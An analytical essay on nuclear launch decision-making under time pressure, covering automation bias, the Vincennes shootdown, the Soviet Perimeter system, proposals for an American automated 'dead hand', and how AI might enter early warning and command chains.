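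The respondents had no time limit, and they were deciding whether to start a nuclear war, not how to respond to an attack. The results are still relevant to a president who has seconds to read a list of options that somebody else wrote. Planners usually add smaller strikes to give a president an alternative to an all-out one. These limited options may well save lives if the president is determined to strike, but they may also lead to a strike that the president would otherwise have refused to order.

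### Automation bias

Much of the information a president hears in those minutes originates from machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. People can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on a recommendation they could have seen was wrong.

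The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in 1999. They gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Half also had a computer that was usually right about when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges were always accurate and showed the error.

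Professional training does not remove the bias. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had run a similar test with 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other signs of a fire were missing. Many later remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never shown.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how automation bias varies with knowledge of AI. They gave representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. Participants could get help from a human or from an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect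 leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also made a difference.

A leader who uses AI for everyday work without understanding how it fails might belong in that over-trusting middle group. But the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake. Earlier research on "algorithm aversion," which Horowitz and Kahn discuss, suggests people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

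Automation bias also weakens the protection of having several people check a warning. Suppose three officers must all accept a false alarm before it reaches the president, and each would do so 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the alarm gets through once in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 20 percent chance that all three simply accept the same computer's warning, it gets through about once in five. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that this kind of over-reliance, more than the technology itself, is the main danger of military AI.

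### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew were exchanging fire with Iranian boats at the time. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire.

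The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the data that the ship's computers had recorded. Its findings differ greatly from the account of many writers, who treat the shootdown as a classic case of automation bias. Kania (2018), for example, writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object.

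| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending toward the ship |
| Speed | Steady, about 380 knots | Accelerating |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Radar could not tell | F-14 |

The military code probably came from another plane. An operator seems to have left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could pick up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Somebody called out "F-14," and others then interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that identification. The crew radioed several warnings and took the lack of a reply as another sign that the plane was hostile. Fogarty concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

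The crew had reason to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark. In Bayesian terms, the crew began with a high estimate of the danger, and poor evidence raised it further. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Aegis contributed to the mistake. Its large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether the plane was climbing, an operator had to read successive altitudes from a smaller display and compare them. This made correct information hard to use in a hurry, but the system did not give the crew a wrong answer that they then accepted. The case instead supports the worry that people who are short of time and expecting an attack may misread a machine that is working. Keeping a human in the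 loop could not have prevented the mistake, since people made the decision, but a computer that announced in plain words that the plane was climbing might have.

Better evidence for the automation-bias argument comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when US Army crews operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Kania attributes the shootdowns to naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators.

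### The Cuban Missile Crisis

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders had days to decide. On October 16, 1962, advisers showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. They mostly discussed air strikes that morning, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. By keeping the discovery secret from Moscow, he gave his advisers most of a week to argue.

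The case for an air strike weakened as they examined it. Air Force commanders could not promise to destroy every missile. A surprise attack would kill Soviet soldiers, and Moscow might retaliate against West Berlin. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared such an attack to Pearl Harbor. On October 22 the president announced a naval blockade, which he could tighten, loosen or follow with an air strike. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

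If Kennedy had been forced to choose on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, he would quite likely have chosen an air strike. The crisis is therefore good evidence that an early preference under pressure can be bad, and that time lets people find a better option that nobody has yet proposed. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to a missile warning, because Kennedy had clear photographs and was deciding whether to attack, with no warheads in the air.

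Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis had days for discussion, but this did not give them control over events elsewhere. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) starts with fearful and more or less rational leaders, then adds failures in military organizations, where many people at many levels could affect the outcome. On October 27, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another without Moscow's permission. In 1914, European governments had several weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo and still went to war.

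### Have training and scepticism worked?

There is evidence that people can resist automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. American duty officers distrusted the false displays of 1979 and 1980, and Stanislav Petrov doubted his satellites in 1983. Chatham House notes that every nuclear state has procedures to prevent accidental use. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that militaries are often conservative about adopting new technology. He expects people to trust a new system too much during the early hype. As they gain experience, they may come to trust it too little, and the goal is to match their trust to its real performance. On his account, automation bias comes partly from inexperience, and training can reduce it.

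The historical record supports this reply for warning crews in peacetime. These officers saw false indications often, practiced constantly and had independent sensors to compare. The record provides much less evidence about the president, who has none of that practice, or about a crew in a crisis. The men on the Vincennes also had training, procedures and good data, but they failed when they were under fire and expected worse. Experience with automation may not help much with nuclear warning either, because operators learn from a system's mistakes, so they learn little from one that rarely fails.

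An experiment could do much to settle the disagreement. Researchers would need real duty officers, and former senior officials to play the president. They would randomly assign each team 7 or 22 minutes to decide, a calm week or a crisis as the setting, and an AI assessment or none. The AI would sometimes be confidently wrong. The teams should face simulated attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise a team that dismissed every warning would get a perfect score. If trained teams with 7 minutes and a mistaken AI assessment still rejected nearly all the false alarms, without dismissing more of the attacks, the optimists would have a strong case. If teams did so only with 22 minutes, or only in a calm week, the Cold War record would be a poor guide to how people would decide in a crisis.

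## Handing the launch decision over in advance

A government wants its nuclear weapons to fire whenever its leader orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often work against the other. Requiring a code that only the president holds prevents a rogue officer from launching a weapon, but an enemy might then prevent retaliation by killing the president. Giving the code to many officers reduces that risk, but it also means more people can start a war by mistake.

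A short decision window makes the dilemma worse. In the submarine attack that Pentagon analysts studied in 1981, missiles would have hit American command posts before an order could go out. A government that fears such an attack can plan to launch on warning, or it can pay for forces and command posts that would survive. It can also hand over the launch decision in advance. Under predelegation, a leader authorizes others to launch if the leader is dead or out of reach. Under automation, a machine takes over some or all of the steps.

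### American predelegation

President Eisenhower secretly approved predelegation in 1957. By the end of 1959, a few senior commanders had instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they had no time to reach the president. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the arrangement in place.

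According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wrote that variants of the arrangement lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably continued after that. He also wrote that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed to mount an attack, contrary to the common belief that neither could physically do so without codes from its president.

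### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had more reason to fear a strike on their command posts, since at most three of them could authorize a launch. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers began designing Perimeter, which became known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed all the leaders. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, got the job of perfecting it, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

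Perimeter could not launch anything until the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switched it on in a crisis by sending a message to a special radio station. According to Blair, this message contained part of the unlock codes, without which lower ranks could not fire missiles. The station could then send a launch order by itself if the other conditions were met.

Perimeter then monitored instruments for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists ground tremors, flashes of light and sudden rises in air pressure. Other accounts add radiation. If the instruments registered an explosion, the system checked its links to the General Staff's war room. If they worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because surviving leaders could give their own orders. If the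 links had failed, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, describes both outcomes.

The order to retaliate was to travel by rocket, because an attack would probably destroy ordinary communications. The radio station would send the order through a buried antenna to launch sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets built to carry a radio message would launch automatically from these sites and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the signal to launch. Blair writes that the nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, would then fire without any action by their local crews.

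The Soviet Union tested the whole chain on November 13, 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the station, which sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual.

### How automatic was it?

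Blair calls Perimeter a doomsday machine. The only people he mentions are a small team at the radio station, who carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the apparatus worked by itself. Kahn (2022), by contrast, writes in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* that Perimeter merely transferred authority from the leadership to junior officers, who still had to decide whether to launch. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

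The evidence about Perimeter comes largely from interviews, including those with former Soviet officials that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull compiled for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Horowitz, who cites two of the interviews, notes that people still disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Blair and Kahn both describe a few people near the end of the process, but disagree about whether those people made a choice or followed a procedure. In practice the difference might have been small. According to Beudot, there were three duty officers in the bunker. They would have known that bombs had exploded, that Moscow was silent and that their orders in this situation were to retaliate. They could have refused, but they would have had no way to find out more.

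Because Perimeter required several conditions at once, a single fault could not set it off. Suppose, for illustration, that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the instruments wrongly register a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 100 chance that the links to the General Staff are down at the same moment. The chance of both happening by coincidence is 1 in 100,000. But one event could also cause both, such as the accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near a command post. If the chance of that is 1 in 5,000, it is 20 times as likely as the coincidence. Blair thought the real risk was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when the General Staff would have had most reason to switch the system on.

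### A reason to wait

According to HFUnderground, Yarynich saw Perimeter as a buffer against hasty decisions. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because it would still launch a retaliatory strike after his death if the warning was true. If the warning was false, nothing would happen.

Suppose a leader thinks a warning has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that a real attack has a 70 percent chance of killing everyone who could order retaliation. If he waits, the chance that the country is attacked and fails to respond is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. If Perimeter has a 90 percent chance of retaliating when the leaders are dead, that falls to 1.4 percent. If he launches at once, there is an 80 percent chance that he has started a nuclear war over a false alarm, with or without Perimeter. Perimeter therefore removes most of the reason to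 launch at once.

Soviet leaders may have wanted such a reason. Burr and Savranskaya recount a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

The buffer could work even though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, because only Soviet leaders had to believe in it. But secrecy prevented the system from deterring an attack, since American planners did not know it existed. Perimeter also removed only one reason to launch early. A leader might still want to use missiles before they were destroyed in their silos, or to destroy enemy missiles before they were launched.

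Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news report in which General Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of the Soviet and Russian missile forces, said in November 2018 that Russia had modernized Perimeter, the system known as Dead Hand. In the same interview, he said that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe. He evidently did not think that a working Dead Hand would make it safe to wait.

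### An American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They thought new Russian and Chinese weapons, including hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles, were leaving the president too little time to decide. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

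Lowther and McGiffin considered three other responses. The United States could build forces that would better survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. That would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before responding. It could adopt a policy of striking pre-emptively when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its opponents, so that they would face the same danger and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin thought this approach had produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but a single country that refused to join could make such an effort fail.

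In their fourth option, the president would choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fit it and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI fails often and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. Their main concern, they wrote, was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. In a later defense in War on the Rocks, they described the article as an "unbounded look" at the problem. By March 2024 they had returned to the idea in an article that War on the Rocks titled *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

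Despite the name, their proposal differs from Perimeter in what would set it off.

| | Trigger | Who or what gives the final order | Could a false report of incoming missiles be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predelegation, as Blair describes it | Signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with national authorities | A senior commander | No |
| Perimeter | Signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with the General Staff, after leaders have switched it on | Duty officers, in most accounts | No |
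| Lowther and McGiffin's AI system | Detection of an attack | The AI, choosing from responses the president has approved | Yes |

The false American alarms of 1979 and 1980 would not have triggered Perimeter, because nothing had exploded. A system built to respond before the first warhead landed could not wait for an explosion. It would automate launch on warning, and its designers would have to make it at least as good at recognizing false alarms as the officers who noticed that their displays did not match the sensors.

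In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) argued that the new Russian weapons had changed the problem little. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so the president would have more time to move to safety. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could threaten ports but not reach the strategic headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but had been for decades.

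O'Brien also doubted that AI could handle the data it would receive. A Go program always has the correct position of every piece, but in a crisis an opponent would feed false information to American sensors and might attack them during conventional fighting. A system that treated a lost data feed as a sign of nuclear attack would be dangerous. O'Brien asked how a system trained to ignore such losses would solve the problem any better than people do.

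He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. He also suggested sending submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort," the sealed instructions that British prime ministers leave for their submarine captains in case the government is destroyed. Such a letter is also a way of settling the decision in advance, but a hidden submarine can wait for days before its captain opens it, which leaves time to discover a false alarm. O'Brien's alternatives therefore deal with the loss of the leadership without making anyone decide faster. They do not protect the silo missiles, but the submarines make losing those missiles much less important.

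The Pentagon showed no enthusiasm for the proposal. Kahn reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI center, said in 2019 that the United States should not and would not give algorithms control over nuclear command.

### Would an automated threat work better?

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Threats to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. Automation could make such a threat easier to believe, because a computer programmed to carry it out would do so anyway.

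In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

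In one version of the first survey, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the system was already on. For the second and third surveys, the researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, in case that wording had exaggerated the contrast.

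Each member of the public read only one version, but the members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39% either way |
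| Willingness to back down | Higher if automated | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower if automated |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when he controlled it. Still, 42 to 47 percent supported defying him, depending on the version. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the study, MPs also found explicit threats of either kind more credible and effective than an ambiguous one. A leader could therefore gain some of the advantage by making an explicit threat without automating it.

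The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought Russia equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the computer and gave way to avoid the worst outcome. But a 39 percent chance counts the same in a calculation of expected losses whether or not one is sure of it, so this explanation works only if MPs disliked the uncertainty itself. Many people do, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 with bets on known and unknown odds. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs might find it easier to explain to voters why they backed down if the threat was unprecedented.

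The experiments provide moderate evidence that automation could make a threat more effective, and weaker evidence that it would make the threat more credible to politicians. Respondents also knew that the system was on, an advantage the threat would probably lack in real life. A government would struggle to prove that its software had no hidden override, and it would have a strong reason to keep one.

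If a leader gave up the override, a Russian radar error over Estonia could set off a nuclear strike even if NATO had done nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they point out that fear of an accident might push the other side to back down, so the danger could appeal to a reckless leader.

### Would any leader give the decision away?

Peter W. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgment to surrender the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, anyone who proposed it would face a public outcry, and only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI all or almost all of the time. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of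 the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

He adds that militaries have little use for AI in this role. They want AI to find and hit moving targets thousands of times in a campaign, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. Like O'Brien, he worries that an opponent might manipulate the data an AI system receives.

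A reader commenting on Singer's article accepted most of this for a first strike but was less confident about retaliation, for which Perimeter had set a clear precedent. The reader also expected leaders to consult AI advisers even if they kept the decision for themselves.

The reply identifies the main weakness in Singer's case. A proud leader may refuse to hand over a decision he expects to make himself, but Perimeter and predelegation apply when he is dead or cannot be reached, so arranging retaliation in advance extends his control. The prospect of a public outcry is not a reliable safeguard either, because Eisenhower, an elected president, delegated his authority in secret. Singer is persuasive about leaders letting a machine choose to start a nuclear war, but his argument gives much less assurance about automatic retaliation.

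Horowitz thinks the appeal of automating launch decisions depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. A country that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack gains little from a fast but unreliable machine, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike may accept the risk of error. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* similarly argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

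Singer expects dictators to keep machines out of launch decisions because they want personal control, but Horowitz thinks the same desire could lead them to automate. A dictator often distrusts his own officers, who might disobey an order to launch, and automation puts fewer people between him and the weapons. The Soviet Perimeter system gives each view some support. It could bypass the missile crews, as Horowitz's argument would predict, but Soviet leaders had to switch it on and, in most accounts, left the last step to officers.

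Horowitz also describes strong reasons for restraint. Militaries want their systems to work, and they test them strictly. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices in a crisis. When the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said he liked having a "man in the loop," particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, by contrast, has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, though Horowitz notes disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

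The historical record fits Horowitz's argument fairly well, but it contains few cases. The Soviet Union had less confidence in its submarines than the United States did, and it automated more. China is the main exception. For decades it had a small and vulnerable arsenal, but it is not known to have built anything like Perimeter. Its leaders seem to have thought that even a slight chance of retaliation would deter an attack, so whether a state automates also depends on how much retaliation it thinks is enough.

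North Korea's behavior is closer to what Horowitz expects. Under a law it adopted in September 2022, its forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. Officers with predelegated authority could carry this out, since the law does not require a computer to give the order. But they would have to act while their leader might still be alive and their information was getting worse. The law also sets a lower threshold than Perimeter did, because danger to the command system would be enough even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

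## Where AI enters the chain of command

A government can reserve the launch decision for its leader and still use AI in nearly every step leading up to it. Some of those steps have involved automation since the Cold War. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes early-warning radars that used computers to filter cluttered signals, and infrared satellites of the 1970s that automatically distinguished a missile's exhaust from the background. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) also treats automation and AI as decades-old parts of nuclear operations.

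Most of the AI now under discussion uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin stresses that people usually cannot trace how an advanced program of this kind reached a particular result, and that the correlations it finds in its data may not reflect causes.

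### From sensor to order

| Step | What goes in | What AI could produce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Infrared and radar readings | A judgment on whether an object is a missile | A harmless object resembles a missile, or the reverse |
| Merging intelligence | Sensor data, images, analysts' reports | One picture of what is happening | An early error spreads, and users cannot tell where it began |
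| Forecasting an attack | News, social media, military movements | An estimate of how likely an attack is | Precautions look like preparations for war |
| Drafting options | Targets, the state of the forces, simulated enemy reactions | A ranked list of responses | The list omits a good option or serves the wrong goal |
| Relaying orders | An order and the condition of the communication links | A working route to the launch crews | The message misses someone who should have received it |

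AI is well suited to detecting launches, because missiles differ from most other objects in measurable ways. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. Both methods could fail on something that closely resembles a missile. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 would have been hard to classify, because its early path looked like a Trident missile's.

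In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Merging data can also spread errors. Shanahan warns that a small mistake can grow as one model's output becomes another's input, including in ordinary intelligence networks that nobody thinks of as nuclear. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. American forces had already begun moving in response to the false 2026 report about a Chinese ship's cargo when officials found the chatbot's mistake. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

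In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found that China's military has requested software to predict political tensions and social unrest from news, social media and business data. Like the KGB's VRYAN model, such software could track many indicators without revealing what a rival intends. Probasco and colleagues add that if Chinese leaders come to rely on software to interpret world events, Washington may have to find new ways to signal its intentions. For example, a bomber patrol meant as a warning might only raise the software's estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

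Hays suggests that AI could help draft options by simulating an opponent's reactions during a crisis and pointing out choices that officials had overlooked. President Kennedy's advisers took days to settle on a blockade of Cuba, so a tool that proposed such an alternative within minutes could be valuable. But the software would also affect which options the president saw, and the options people are shown strongly affect what they choose. Lin thinks AI is better at tasks with a measurable answer, such as planning a cruise missile's flight path, than at recommending a course of action, which depends on judging what an opponent intends. Researchers have tested language models as advisers in simulated crises.

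Once the president has decided, AI could help deliver the order. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* covers a 2025 panel where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed this use. Software could detect jamming or a broken link and reroute a message faster than an operator could. Hays rates automatic rerouting a medium risk because it might bypass a key official and so shift authority to someone else without anyone deciding to.

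### No real attacks to learn from

Machine learning works best with many examples and a quick way to check the answers. American early-warning crews assess at least one missile launch a day, but they have never seen a nuclear missile attack. Engineers could train a system on real launches, but they would have to simulate the attacks. The system would then be good at recognizing the attacks its designers had imagined. Wiener raised the same problem in 1960 about machines that learn war from games, and AI Frontiers lists the lack of data on real attacks among the reasons not to trust AI with nuclear decisions.

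Without real attacks, nobody can measure how often a system would miss one. Engineers can measure false alarms, but only slowly, and a major software update would restart the measurement. If serious false alarms occur at a rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when r × T is about 3. Ten years without a serious false alarm would therefore be compatible with a rate of 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years.

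Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. An enemy has good reason to study a warning system and manipulate what its sensors detect, something weather forecasters don't face. An attacker might disguise a real launch as a test. A nuclear rival would have less reason to fake an attack, because doing so might provoke a real one, but a third party might fake one to start a war between two others. AI Frontiers reports that China has used war games to prepare for battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort the other's picture of events.

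An enemy could also try to fool AI that schedules repairs or plans targets in peacetime, but people would usually have time to find the mistake. Lin considers a use of AI less risky if people have time to review the output, can compare it with a known truth and can limit the damage from an error. In early warning, officers have minutes to review an alarm, and they may not learn whether it is real until warheads land or fail to land. If the president has launched on a false alarm by then, nobody can undo the mistake.

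Lin argues that an AI system merging all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce. But that depends on where the system got its data. The officers who caught the error had direct satellite and radar feeds to compare with NORAD's display, and an AI system with the same feeds could have caught it too. The episode is better evidence for keeping independent feeds than for keeping AI out of early warning.

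Merging data could weaken that independence. In the earlier example of a crisis week, when radar confirms a satellite alarm, the chance that the alarm is false is about 1 in 580. If one AI model interprets both kinds of data, and the same flaw makes it misread both in 10 percent of false alarms, that chance rises to about 1 in 54. A president who still treated the satellites and radar as independent sources would be far too confident in a confirmed alarm.

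### Could AI give leaders more time?

Agahi argues that AI could help operators rule out false alarms and recognize when a faulty sensor has caused one. Past alarms give some idea of how much this would have helped. Software that looks for odd patterns could have caught the stray twos of June 1980, but a much simpler check might have too. In 1983, the Soviet warning satellites were new, so engineers would have had few examples of sunlight on high clouds to train a system on. In 1995, the Russian radar crews needed the notice that Norway had sent weeks earlier, and an ordinary shared database could have given it to them.

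AI could still give the president more time to decide. In the earlier time budget for a submarine attack, the president has about 7 minutes. If AI cut the crews' assessment from 3 minutes to 1, and receiving and carrying out the order took 1 minute less, the president would have 10 minutes. Faster assessment would also leave fewer alarms unresolved at the deadline. In the earlier illustration of a four-week crisis, halving the average time to resolve an alarm nearly eliminated the risk of reaching the deadline with one unresolved.

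That large reduction assumes AI speeds up the hard cases as much as the easy ones. If it instantly cleared only the alarms officers would have settled within a minute anyway, the average time would fall, but the difficult alarms would take as long as before and the danger would hardly change. AI would have to help with alarms like those of March 1980 and November 1979, which took officers five or six minutes to resolve.

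Officials would also have to give the saved time to the president. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making." That could give a president the facts sooner and more time to think, or it could lead officers to expect an answer sooner. Hays warns that automation could lead officers to act before other sensors have confirmed a warning, and wants planners to put resilience ahead of speed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, raises the possibility that decisions will speed up until people have to rely on AI to keep pace. AI can therefore add time to think, but only if rules stop commanders from using that time to launch faster.

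### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could make a first strike more tempting even if no government used it for nuclear warning or command. Both Lin and Shanahan worry about AI that could find the forces a country expects to survive an attack. To detect a submarine, a navy must pick out a faint signal from a noisy ocean. Software can learn how a stretch of sea normally sounds and how temperature and salinity affect how sound travels there, then flag anything unusual.

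Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests covering much of this work, including projects to record underwater noise, map salinity and predict water temperatures, and algorithms to identify objects from sonar data. One request described a worldwide system that would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature. The researchers connect China's interest in American submarines with a possible war over Taiwan, so the main targets may be submarines that attack ships. But the same software might also help find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and American planners could not safely assume otherwise.

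To disarm a country, an attacker would have to find all its missile submarines at about the same time. The table shows the chance of this if finding one submarine doesn't change the chance of finding another.

| Chance of finding each submarine | One submarine at sea | Eight submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 43% |

With eight submarines at sea, even very good tracking would probably miss at least one, and that one could still destroy many cities. A country like Britain, which may have only one missile submarine on patrol, has much less protection. The figures for eight submarines may also be too reassuring, because a technique that finds one may work on others of the same design.

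Militaries hide mobile missiles on land, where drones and satellites can look for them. The 2026 war with Iran roughly tested how well AI helps with the search. According to AI Frontiers, American drones hunted hidden missiles for months while Iranian crews tried to fire them first. A disarming nuclear strike, by contrast, would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's launchers at once. Against Russia or China, the attacker would also have to search a much larger country, where its drones could not circle freely.

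AI is therefore unlikely to make a disarming strike safe for the attacker soon, at least against a large and varied arsenal. But fear of such a strike could grow before then. AI Frontiers points out that governments can count a rival's ships and missiles but have much more trouble estimating its AI capabilities. A government that overestimated them might disperse its forces, prepare to launch on warning or delegate launch authority. These steps might alarm its rival in turn.

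### Flash war

Automated conventional forces could also cause a nuclear crisis by fighting each other faster than people can intervene. Writers call this kind of fighting a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

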